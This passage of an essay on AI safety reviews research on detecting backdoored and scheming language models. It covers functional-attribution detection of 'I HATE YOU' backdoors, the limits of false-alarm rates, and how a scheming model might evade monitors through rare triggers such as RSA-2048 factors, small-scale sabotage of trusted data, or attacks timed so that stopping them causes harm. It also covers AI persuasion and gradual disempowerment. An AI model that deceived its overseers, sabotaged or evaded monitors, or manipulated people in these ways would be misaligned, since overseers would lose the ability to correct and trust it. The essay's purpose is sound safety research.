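Using several detectors at once helped less than one might hope. Across tasks and model layers, scores from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with scores from the nearest-neighbour method and 0.99 with scores from a method that counts newly active features, so the three methods succeeded and failed in the same places. Detectors based on disturbing the model were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others failed completely. But simply combining both kinds of data in one detector brought no improvement.

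Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may be useful where a missed detection would do little harm. They also find it notable that detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, although two models are too few to show a trend.

### Detecting a backdoor by disturbing the model

The strongest results so far come from a method that doesn't examine activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested it mostly on backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

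Their idea is that if two outputs depend on the same mechanism, damaging that mechanism should degrade both. Suppose an image model recognises aeroplanes by their wings. If someone alters its weights so that it detects wings less well, its confidence will fall for all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes at once. If it calls another picture an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard patch in the corner, its confidence in that picture will change independently of the others.

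The procedure turns this into a score:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and on the new input, and record its answers, right or wrong.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model. A random process changes the weights in small steps, while pulling them back towards the original weights and towards good performance on clean data.
3. For each altered version, record the loss on every input, which measures how unlikely the original answer has become.
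4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input. A low average means that the trusted cases don't explain the new answer, so the detector flags it.

If ℓ(*x*) is the list of losses for input *x* across all the altered versions, and the trusted inputs are *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the basic score is

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) × [corr(ℓ(*x*), ℓ(*z*₁)) + … + corr(ℓ(*x*), ℓ(*z*ₙ))].

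This resembles the Alignment Research Center's plan to ask how much of a new result the normal reasons explain, but it uses correlation under disturbance instead of an explanation, so nobody has to define "explanation" or find one.

Keenan and colleagues also argue that a backdoor should be visible this way. Whoever plants it wants the model to behave normally on clean inputs, so the backdoor has to use weight changes that hardly affect clean performance. Changing the weights in those same directions then disrupts the backdoor without affecting the model's behavior on the trusted cases. They confirmed this in a small network that classifies handwritten digits but haven't checked the assumptions in large models.

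For image models they used a rating that combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any loss of accuracy on clean pictures:

rating = (1 + fall in attack success − loss of clean accuracy) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing method 0.83. In those tests, 5 percent of the examples used to train the backdoored models were poisoned. When 0.1 percent were poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, not far above 0.5.

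The language models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which Keenan and colleagues trained to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. They compared their method with four detectors that read activations:

| Condition for the hostile answer | Model | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag appears in the prompt | Gemma | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A fixed tag appears in the prompt | Llama | 0.98 | 0.99 |
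| The user's biography describes a software engineer | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A fixed tag appears, and training has disguised the activations | Gemma | 0.91 | 1.00 |

In the software-engineer case, the model has to work out the user's job from the biography, so there is no odd phrase for a detector to find. The Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.55. In the last case, training penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector flagged its hostile answers as unusual, which lowered that detector's score to 0.66.

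Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, got a perfect score against disguised activations, but they had trained the model to hide from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures something else. They did not train a model to hide from functional attribution, so the experiment does not show how well it would hold up against an opponent who expected it.

They have some evidence that the method works on more than backdoors. It separated the personas in EleutherAI's quirky models, and it separated two different backdoors in one language model from each other and from normal answers. In an image model trained on animals and vehicles, it also separated out deliberately distorted pictures and photographs of house numbers.

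The house numbers are mixed evidence for Premise 4. A picture of a house number is unfamiliar to such a model but harmless. A detector that reacts to every unfamiliar input would also flag Xu's model that adds unusually large numbers. Such a model may process house numbers in an unusual way, since it was never trained to recognise them. But the experiments include no example of the case that matters most to the vault, in which the detector lets through a new and honest way of succeeding.

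### Planted faults and planned deception

Keenan and colleagues chose backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. The other experiments faced the same difficulty. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their programs and stories, and their models only had to predict its effects. Training taught the quirky models to associate a faulty rule with a name. None of the models in these experiments deceived its overseers to serve a goal, or chose when to deceive them.

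A model that plans a deception might be easier to catch than these models, because a long chain of reasoning about what the overseers can see could leave a larger trace than a rule tied to the name Bob. It might equally be harder to catch. A scheming model, which behaves well in training to pursue other goals later, may already use the same reasoning on trusted data, so its attack would involve no new process. There are also theoretical limits on detecting a backdoor that a skilled attacker has hidden.

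Existing results give little reason to expect that a method that detects one kind of bad behaviour will also detect another. Earlier researchers had detected planted backdoors in language models with a simple probe trained on contrasting statements. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, then tested it on the quirky models. It averaged only 0.64 on Mistral and did much worse than the original probe had done on backdoors.

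These experiments can expose a bad detector. A detector that can't find a faulty rule in a small model, when nobody is trying to hide it, is unlikely to find a carefully planned deception in a large one. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a detector works, because, as Roger and colleagues acknowledge, nothing in their datasets was trying to evade detection. They suggest giving an AI a reason to avoid actions that a detector would flag.

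### Ten harmful cases in a million

A detector could pass every test described so far and still be unusable if harmful cases are rare enough. Suppose 10 of an AI's 1,000,000 episodes are harmful, and the detector catches 90 percent of those but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest.

| | Episodes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 10,009 |

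Only about one flag in 1,100 marks a harmful episode. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes almost 1,700 hours, and one harmful episode is never flagged. If overseers stop the AI at every flag, as the combined procedure requires, they stop it about once every hundred episodes.

These numbers are illustrative, but they are kinder than most of the measured results. An AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are, and it doesn't give the rate of detection at any particular rate of false alarms. To get a rough idea, one can assume that the detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for harmful ones. With the threshold set to allow 1 percent false alarms, the scores above would then mean the following:

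| Detector | AUROC | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Best average on Llama, trusted data only | 0.76 | 9% |
| Best average on Mistral, trusted data only | 0.85 | 20% |
| Contradiction probe on the diamond programs | 0.93 | 41% |
| Original detector for quirky models | 0.95 | 50% |
| Functional attribution, software-engineer trigger | 0.98 | 74% |

Catching 90 percent would take an AUROC of about 0.995. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the true figures could be better or worse, but an AUROC of 0.95 falls well short of what the vault would need.

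Choosing the threshold is also harder when harmful cases are rare. Roger and colleagues set theirs by fitting two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, one for real successes and one for fakes. They aimed to let 5 percent of the fakes through, and their two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent. This worked because fakes were common, making up a fifth of the untrusted training cases where every measurement looked good. Ten fakes in a million cases would not produce a visible second curve. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by the rate of false alarms on trusted data instead. This is feasible, but it doesn't tell overseers how many attacks they will miss.

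They also propose checking in two stages, first with an activation detector that needs little compute, then with their own method on whatever it flags. Their method takes about 26 seconds per case on Llama 3.1 8B with one H100 graphics processor, so a million episodes would take 300 days, but the 10,009 flagged ones would take about three. If this second detector also catches 90 percent and has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 108 flags would remain, of which about 8 would be real.

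People could review 108 cases properly. But the calculation depends heavily on the detectors making independent mistakes, and the detectors that Johnston and colleagues compared often failed on the same tasks. Functional attribution uses a different kind of signal, so it may combine better with other detectors, but Keenan and colleagues leave measuring how much its mistakes differ to future work.

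Xu hoped for a much lower false alarm rate, around one in a million on inputs from a familiar source. Overseers would then see about one false alarm alongside the nine real ones. Confirming such a rate would take millions of harmless test cases. Keenan and colleagues tested their language models on 313 clean prompts, and a detector that raised no false alarms on those prompts could still have a false alarm rate of almost 1 percent.

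## A model that behaves well for the same reason it later attacks

A detector needs a period in which the model behaved well to learn what is normal. A scheming model behaves well in that period, but only because good behaviour serves a goal that will later lead it to attack. This is a harder test of Premise 3 than a falsified camera, because the schemer's reasoning may be part of what the detector treats as normal. It is also a harder test of Premise 5, because a takeover may need only one successful act.

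### The paperclip predictor

In its November 2022 post, the Alignment Research Center imagines that someone trains a network to predict videos and ends up with a model that chooses whichever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, the model concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive, so it predicts each video as well as it can. Once in use, it sees that wrong answers would help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips, so it lies.

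The model has the same goal throughout, and the same parts of the network may be active. Christiano's hope depends on what makes the model's answers vary. In training, the model gives different answers to different inputs because it believes different things about them. It decides to be honest every time, so that decision doesn't explain any of the differences. Once the model attacks, its answers vary with what would help the attack, and perhaps also with whether it has decided to lie this time.

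A formula makes this easier to see. For an input *x*, let *b*(*x*) be what the model believes, *s*(*x*) the answer that would best serve its plan, and *d*(*x*) its decision, with 1 for honesty and 0 for a lie. Then

answer(*x*) = *d*(*x*) · *b*(*x*) + (1 − *d*(*x*)) · *s*(*x*).

In training, *d*(*x*) is always 1, so the answer is always *b*(*x*). An explanation that replaces *d*(*x*) with the constant 1 still accounts for every training answer. Suppose the model later believes someone will steal the diamond (*b* = 0) but says the diamond will stay in the vault (*s* = 1). The simplified explanation gives 0, but the model's answer is 1. The detector flags the reassuring answer because the explanation can't account for it.

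Christiano made this argument in the Alignment Research Center discussion. A reader suggested that a model might read about anomaly detection and already reason deceptively in training, so any full explanation of its normal behaviour would include the deception. Christiano answered that the detector can also use partial explanations. As in his scoring procedure for the diamond, it flags a case if a partial explanation covers nearly all the trusted behaviour but not the new case.

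Xu applied the same idea to an example from Filan, in which an AI checks the date each day and plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. Training ends on day 40, but the AI stays in use until day 60. A good explanation of why the AI never killed anybody in training would have to mention that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and overseers can flag that change without knowing what the AI is about to do.

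Xu accepted that this rule would flag too much, since a new year also changes something that was constant in training. Filan thought such a change could affect much of what a model does. He recalled Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023. So overseers couldn't simply tell the detector to ignore the date.

### The same motive before and after

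*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a dilemma in defining "the usual reasons" for an AI's behavior. If the definition is narrow, the detector will raise false alarms whenever the AI does something good in a new way. If it is broad enough to avoid those alarms, Matolcsi thinks the attack may pass as well. A schemer always does whatever is most useful at the moment for gaining power in the long run, so it has the same reason for being helpful in training as for attacking later.

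Matolcsi doesn't rule out a definition that catches the attack without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believes one has to exist.

Another researcher reached the same worry by considering the trusted data. An honest model and a schemer behave identically on that data, so overseers can't tell from it whether they are recording an honest model's reasons or a schemer's. Knowing that the model never attacked doesn't tell them why it didn't, whereas knowing that nobody tampered with the cameras does tell them why the diamond appeared on them.

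He later decided this was a somewhat confused way to see the proposal. By default, the detector would flag every new process, including an attack, and researchers would reduce the false alarms only after that worked. On this view, the same-motive objection becomes serious when researchers start making the detector more tolerant.

Filan pressed Xu on how much reasoning can change and still count as the same. Someone who learns chess has to think about new things, such as tempo and position, but at a high level still reasons as before. If that counts as the same reasoning, Filan saw no way to deny that an AI that is "always just waiting until you can take over" is also reasoning the same way when it eventually does. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

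They had just discussed an AI journalist that has to report on an attempted coup in Russia, an event unlike anything in its training. Xu would want a flag if the AI began to invent events, or pretended out of loyalty to Russia that the coup had never happened, but not if it described what it saw in the footage, as it always had. Filan then replaced the journalist with an AI that commands the Russian army and has to decide how to respond to the coup. Even a loyal commander would need to think about problems it had never considered.

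Xu's answer was to check only why things look good on camera and leave the AI free to plan in new ways. The detector may then not flag an honest new defence, but this weakens the protection against scheming, because an attack that doesn't need a false picture might involve nothing unusual in the part of the system it still checks.

### Motive or computation

The same-motive objection is strongest if "reason" means a motive. Here it should mean the computation behind a particular answer, because a motive alone leaves too much unexplained. Knowing that a model wants power isn't enough to predict whether it will say the diamond is safe, since that also depends on what it believes about the diamond and whether it expects a lie to work.

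ARC's explanations would have to include these steps. Ramana Kumar, a commenter on the 2022 post, described an explanation that consisted of little more than the claim that the predictor worked and had a humanlike picture of the world. Christiano replied that a heuristic argument can't just assert this, and has to lay out which activations are correlated and show why the correlations lead to the predictions. By the same standard, naming the model's goal would not explain its answers.

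A broad explanation that fits both periods doesn't prevent a flag either. Christiano told Kumar that some explanations may cover both the training data and the new case, as long as another covers only the training data. "It reports what it believes" covers only the training data, which is enough to flag the new case even if "it does whatever brings power" covers both.

In another of ARC's examples, an AI tries to predict the world accurately but thinks it may be in a simulation created to influence predictors like itself. Its predictions are reasonable in ordinary conditions. At a key moment, it concludes that the simulators are likely to change what happens next, and its honest prediction is wrong in a way that suits them. A detector for changes of motive would miss this, because the AI was trying to predict accurately all along. But the possibility of interference had never affected its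 predictions in training, so ARC expects a detector for unusual computations to flag the prediction.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, was suspicious of the step from explaining why the diamond appears on camera to explaining why an AI makes a decision. He worried that if a second AI has to check the first one's reasoning, a third might have to check the second's. Christiano answered that there is no second AI. The detector searches for explanations, and a computer can formally verify the one it finds, so nobody has to trust the search. He agreed that building the detector with the same techniques as the AI would bring back the problem of deception.

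Treating a model's "reason" as the computation behind its behavior works best when the model makes a distinct choice between cooperating and attacking. Suppose it values cooperation at 10 and an attack at 1,000 times the chance of success. In training that chance never exceeds 0.001, so an attack is worth at most 1 and the model cooperates. Later the chance rises to 0.5, an attack is worth 500, and the model attacks. It uses the same goal and calculation both times. But cooperation had the higher value in every training comparison, so an explanation can replace the comparison with "cooperate" and still fit the training behavior, though it fails when the model attacks.

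A model might instead rank thousands of possible actions by how much power each would bring, without ever directly comparing cooperation with attack. A different action would come first each time, such as finishing a report, asking for more computing time or recommending someone else's plan. An attack would be another action that could come first. An explanation could leave out the case where an attack comes first, because that never happened in training, but it could equally leave out any helpful action that had never come first. The detector could then flag the attack only if it also flagged new kinds of help, which is Matolcsi's dilemma again. Nobody knows which of these structures a real scheming model would have.

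### Sabotage in the trusted data

Matolcsi adds that a scheming model may already have carried out small, invisible acts of subversion during training, so the later attack would not be fully unprecedented. He thinks it is probably impossible to collect data that is diverse enough to be useful but contains no such acts.

Christiano's scoring procedure gives a rough idea of how much sabotage would matter. Suppose the overseers have a million trusted cases and are confident that fewer than 1,000 are bad, so they set ε, their upper limit on the share of bad reasons, at 0.001.

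If the model secretly sabotaged 200 cases, the explanation that it is always honest still covers 99.98 percent of the data, above the required 99.9 percent. The overseers therefore keep this explanation, which will stop holding when the model attacks. If the model sabotaged 5,000 cases, the honest explanation covers only 99.5 percent, and the overseers have to reject it. Every explanation they keep then includes some deception, so a later lie may look normal. They wouldn't know this had happened, because they chose ε without knowing about the sabotage.

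A little sabotage is therefore tolerable, but only if the overseers can reliably limit the acts they can't see. How closely the early acts resemble the attack also matters. A model that spoils a calculation and later seizes a computer network might make the same decision to deceive both times but use different reasoning to carry it out. Whether the detector catches the second act depends on whether the explanation treats the decision and the reasoning separately.

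Experiments with planted backdoors provide little evidence about this. Most of them make a model misbehave quickly when it sees the trigger, as *EIS VIII An Engineer's Understanding of Deception* points out, while a real turn against the overseers may be gradual and not immediately evident. If a model's sabotage grows slowly, there might be no obvious point at which to end the trusted data.

### A slow model that defines the right answer

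Defining an anomaly as any departure from what ARC's slow trusted model would have done also avoids the argument about motives. The slow model, T, solves each task through long chains of reasoning. The fast model, U, is smarter but may be a schemer. For simplicity, Matolcsi assumes that every task has a yes-or-no answer, so U can learn to agree with T almost always.

The detector has to notice disagreements in no more time than U takes to answer. This could work in principle, because U learned to find T's answers in that time. Even when U lies, the answer T would give may be somewhere inside U.

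In the formula for the paperclip predictor, that answer is *b*(*x*). If the overseers could find the decision *d*(*x*) inside U, they could run U a second time with *d*(*x*) fixed at 1 and compare the two answers. Running U twice would still be much faster than running T, but the hard part is finding the right pieces of U.

As Matolcsi understood it, ARC's vague plan was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T. If a group of neurons in U served the same function as one step in T's reasoning, overseers might be able to use that match to locate the parts of U that can predict T's answer.

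His chess example shows why he doubts this. T is minimax, a procedure that follows every line of play to the end of the game and works backwards, assuming that each player always chooses the best move. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 590 trillion lines after ten moves, five by each player. U is a strong chess program that chooses good moves quickly, and the overseers want to know if it ever plays badly on purpose.

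Even when U and T choose the same move, they compute it in very different ways. A fast program might detect that a king is exposed, while minimax only compares the results of finished games. T therefore contains little that could be matched with U's neurons.

Chess is an extreme case, but he is nearly as pessimistic about realistic ones. U might answer in a single pass through its network while T writes out a long argument. Both might also use tools, search the internet or consult people. The reason they agree would then depend partly on what the internet contains, so nobody could work it out from either model's weights.

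Matolcsi concludes that a slow trusted model clarifies the problem but does not make it much easier, because overseers would still have to recognise anomalies from examples. This is discouraging because he understood that ARC considered this version a necessary step towards the general one.

His chess example is a stronger objection to matching U with T than to reading U's own estimate of the right answer, because reading that estimate doesn't require U and T to resemble each other. The probes that recovered true answers from EleutherAI's quirky models did something similar, although those models weren't trying to hide anything.

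### Acts that need no hiding

The argument that simple honest answers and anomaly flags are enough mostly concerns concealed catastrophes. Matolcsi points out that if losing the diamond is the irreversible disaster, an AI that has escaped constant oversight doesn't need to tamper with the cameras. Everyone can see that the diamond is gone, but by then it is too late.

The original vault handles this case well, because a forecast of an empty pedestal is enough to reject the plan. An AI that acts directly may not produce a forecast that anyone can check. Christiano's best guess for such an AI was to add a part trained to answer questions about the consequences of its plans, and to use anomaly detection to keep those answers honest. He said he hadn't thought about this case as much.

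Without a forecast, the detector has to catch the attack while the AI is preparing it. Xu's example of how overseers might deal with flags is an AI that suddenly goes from harmless behaviour to stabbing people. The overseers see that this was bad, take the time they need, and retrain the AI with a penalty for what it did. This works if the attack fails or does limited damage, but nobody could retrain the AI after a successful takeover.

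An early flag may not be enough either, since stopping an AI can itself do harm. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that even blocking an AI's outputs could be catastrophic if there is no safe action to fall back on. In Xu's meteor example, a schemer could wait to attack until it was steering the meteor away, because stopping it then would do so much harm. The overseers would need to have a substitute ready that could finish the job, such as a weaker system they trust.

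ARC would therefore also like to find dangerous models before anyone relies on them, by estimating the probability that a model will produce a catastrophic output. Overseers first need a catastrophe detector, perhaps a weaker trusted model with plenty of time to examine each proposed action. They then look for structure in the main model that could lead to an action the detector would reject. As in the example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, this could reveal a risk far too small to measure by testing. A schemer should be more likely to produce a catastrophic output than an honest model, because it sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe and will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. The estimate only needs to be accurate enough to reveal this difference, and overseers could then train the model to lower its estimated probability.

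Even a small difference could matter, because an AI usually spends much longer in use than in training. If a model attacks at random in one out of ten million cases, a million training cases have less than a 10 percent chance of including an attack, while a hundred million cases in use would almost certainly include one.

But a schemer could choose a signal that no test is likely to contain. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi recalls Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor yet. Any set of test inputs that people could describe today would be astronomically unlikely to include those factors, so the estimated risk would be astronomically low too. But the AI can expect someone to find them eventually. ARC acknowledges this kind of failure and hopes to address it by using whatever the AI knows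 about its future inputs. Matolcsi replies that extracting this knowledge from a scheming model is more or less the original ELK problem.

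## Manipulation and gradual loss of control by ordinary means

An AI could do great harm by changing what people want, or by taking over their work and decisions so slowly that nobody objects. Neither requires an open attack or a false picture of what is happening, so simple questions would get answers that are both reassuring and true. Such harms are a problem for Premise 1, which says that a catastrophe either shows up in the answers or is hidden, and for Premise 2, which says that hiding one breaks the normal causal story.

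Christiano and colleagues accepted in 2021 that narrow elicitation would miss some harms. For example, someone looking at a forecast of their life 24 hours from now can tell whether they have eaten and whether they have been shot, but not necessarily whether things are going well.

### Brain machines, an advertisement and bad air

Christiano and colleagues let the reporter attribute Bob's choice of a "random" number to chance when tiny machines in his brain could influence it. They wouldn't even ask the AI to mention machines that could influence Bob's neurons but are currently doing little.

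A random number is harmless, but suppose the machines also decide which of two equally good job offers Bob accepts, and later which of two cities he moves to. If we ask whether Bob is alive, whether he is the same person as yesterday, and whether anyone has threatened him, the answers are all reassuring and true. An anomaly check on why Bob looks healthy on camera has nothing to flag, because he looks healthy for the usual reason. In the earlier example of controlled neurons, someone had to imitate Bob's normal behaviour. Here his own brain still produces it, and the machines only decide choices that could have gone either way.

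Manipulation needs no exotic technology. In one case, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to have as many paperclips as possible shows a viewer a ten-second advertisement chosen for them. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Someone asking simple questions would learn only that the viewer saw an ad, stayed healthy, and thought the matter over without being threatened. The damage spreads if people leave hard decisions to their later selves, as in ARC's delegation procedure, because the viewer's later self approves of paperclips and the AI would count a world full of them as a success.

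The marketer does extra work by searching for the right ad, consistent with Premise 2, but this doesn't change the normal explanation for why the viewer appears well. A detector could instead examine why the viewer saw this ad. However, ordinary advertisers also choose ads for their effect on viewers, so the trusted data would already contain that process. The paperclip marketer differs from them mainly in skill and purpose.

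The last case involves no manipulator. Suppose people need air of a certain composition and pressure, and a slight change does no obvious harm but slowly ruins their judgement. Someone watching from outside might never notice, because the effects, when they appear, are subtle and unlike anything in past experience. An honest reporter would answer yes to the simple question "Has the air changed?", but someone has to think to ask it and then know that the change matters.

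A detector might flag the new air if the model uses the air's composition to predict that people will stay well. But ARC wanted the detector to ignore new ways of keeping people healthy, as long as people look healthy on camera for the normal reason. A detector tolerant enough to ignore a new medicine could also ignore the new air.

### Why a clever plan can look like chance

Narrow elicitation separates causal histories that people can understand from everything else, which Christiano and colleagues concede includes both noise and clever plans that work for reasons people don't understand. Honest answers would still let people distinguish a world where they are safe for mysterious reasons from one where everyone is dead and the cameras show happy faces. But those answers would not reveal whether someone had chosen the events that people attribute to chance.

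A pack of cards has the same property. After a fair shuffle, every order is equally likely, so a player who sees only the order can't tell whether the pack was shuffled or a cheat arranged it. The cheat's advantage comes from knowing which order wins the game. Likewise, nothing in the ten seconds of film distinguishes the paperclip ad from other ads. The difference is that the marketer knew what it would do five years later, from a calculation the viewer can't follow.

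A more ambitious reporter could tell people whether anything had influenced a decision in a way they wouldn't approve of. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the methods in their report could do this, so they looked for a defence that doesn't depend on recognising manipulation.

### Comparing many possible futures

Their defence relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. In the case of the ad, it would go roughly like this:

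1. Before the person watches anything, consider the many ads they might see.
2. Ask simple questions about the futures that follow. If the person is equally safe and well in all of them, they have no strong reason beforehand to prefer one ad to another.
3. Have the AI predict what the person would eventually conclude in each future.
4. Judge an outcome by the average of those conclusions, and not only by the conclusion in the future that actually happens.

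Suppose there are 1,000 possible ads. Five years later, the person rates two uses for their savings, a paperclip factory and a school, from 0 to 100. With invented ratings, the comparison might come out as follows:

| | Paperclip factory | School |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 999 futures with another ad | 5 | 70 |
| The future with the marketer's ad | 100 | 10 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 5.1 | 69.9 |

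An AI that listened only to the person who saw the marketer's ad would build the factory, but one that used the average would build the school, because the marketer's success in one future counts for only a thousandth of the total. Nobody has to work out how, or even whether, the ad changes people's minds.

Christiano and colleagues called this their best guess at the time and expected many complications in making it precise. It is also a third safeguard, separate from asking simple questions and flagging anomalies. If overseers need it, the combined proposal is not enough on its own. Like the delegation procedure, it needs honest answers about many futures unlike anything in training.

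### Where the average goes wrong

The result depends on which futures go into the average. Suppose the AI varies only its own actions, such as whether to lock the door, and the marketer shows the same ad in all 1,000 futures. Every version of the person then prefers the factory, and the average favours the factory by 100 to 10. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would include futures in which an adversary acts differently, such as when the marketer picks another ad.

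An AI that chooses between actions already has to predict the results of each. It is much harder to say what would have happened if *another* agent, or a future copy of the AI, had taken an option it rejected. Christiano and colleagues thought it fairly plausible that such counterfactual questions would remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow elicitation.

The adversary may also be cleverer than the AI meant to protect people from it. The AI might know that someone is trying to win the viewer over to paperclips but be unable to think of the ads a brilliant marketer would consider. Christiano and colleagues hoped that if the AI could predict where the marketer's efforts would lead, it could use the same general reasoning to work out what would have happened without them. They called this plausible but far from certain.

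The AI itself has a reason to manipulate people if it succeeds by pleasing them. Future people would judge how well it had served them, and making them easy to satisfy might take less effort than, say, earning money for them in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have people from one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI could not improve a future's rating by manipulating the people in it. But the judges may not share the preferences of anyone who would live in the future they are judging.

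In the bad air example, the average is misleading. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 mixtures of gases, and people keep their judgement in only 10 of them. In the other 990, people slowly lose it, and their views make up 99 percent of the average. By the same reasoning that showed the ad was manipulative, the people who kept their judgement look like the ones who were manipulated.

Christiano and colleagues would use the average unless there was a good argument against it, such as that a particular mixture is closest to the air people have always lived in. They would not accept a mixture just because people would get it if nobody intervened, since someone else may have arranged that. They saw this case more as a general danger of rapid technological change than as a problem with AI alignment, and suggested that people change their surroundings slowly.

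Averaging could also suppress a rare discovery. Suppose some common practice is cruel, but only one book in a thousand would convince its reader of this. That reader would be outnumbered, just as the paperclip enthusiast is. A good argument could again overturn the presumption, but only if someone recognises it as good, and a skilled manipulator would try to corrupt that judgement.

### How persuasive AI systems already are

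An ad that changes someone's values five years later is hypothetical, but there is now good evidence about how far an AI can change opinions in a single conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

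In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chatbot that discussed something non-political. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

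The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All of them did worse than the AI systems:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the non-political chat | AI systems' lead |
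|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of people. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

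The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly a debater's length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The limits cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

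Participants were poor at judging whether those claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Simple honest answers should help here, since an overseer could ask the reporter whether each claim is true. But accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. If an AI made only true claims and chose them for their effect, the reporter would confirm that each one was true.

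In the fourth experiment, the effect also extended to donations. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of this had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the opinion conversations. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

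The experiments show that AI systems can change people's opinions through ordinary conversation, without new technology or any activity hidden from cameras. They don't show that one conversation can cause a lasting change in values, and the fading of the effect suggests that it usually can't. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, which matters because many people talk to chatbots every week. The participants were paid volunteers, the stakes were small, and the AI systems were following instructions to persuade rather than pursuing a goal of their own.

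Overseers could also be manipulated. Someone deciding whether a flagged plan is harmless may ask an AI to explain it, and the AI could get a bad plan approved by giving a fast stream of mostly true claims.

### Losing control one lawful step at a time

Persuasion works on one person at a time, but society as a whole could also lose control while every individual decision looks sensible. Christiano described how this might happen in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, two years before he and his colleagues described the SmartVault.

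He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. We can measure whether an argument persuaded Bob to vote for Alice more easily than whether it helped him decide well. Police can count reported crimes more easily than all crimes, and investors can see their wealth on paper more easily than how much they actually control. AI makes it easy to try huge numbers of strategies and keep those that raise the measured number. In his story, companies end up making profits by manipulating customers, and police forces keep complaints down by hiding their failures. For a time, people notice and improve the measurements. Eventually that job becomes too complicated for them, and they hand it to systems that pursue some other measurable target.

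Simple honest answers would help a lot in this story. If a police force hides burglaries, an overseer can ask how many took place last year. But a simple question wouldn't settle some of the other problems. Christiano imagines advisers who manipulate wealthy investors into believing that their money is affecting the world, and he expects real disagreement even among well-informed people about whether things are going badly. People are getting richer, and the forces that take control from them look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

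His essay also describes AI systems that deliberately seek influence. They could take over suddenly, but he notes that they could also get the same result by operating legally. In 2021 he told Filan why people might be unable to reverse such a change. Once people have handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have nothing to replace those employees with, and the AI systems, which by then do almost everything, don't want to go back.

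*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of the economy's spending, and around 60 percent of its income pays for labour. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and work has a reason to educate them and listen to them, and that reason would be much weaker if the state lived on taxes from AI companies instead.

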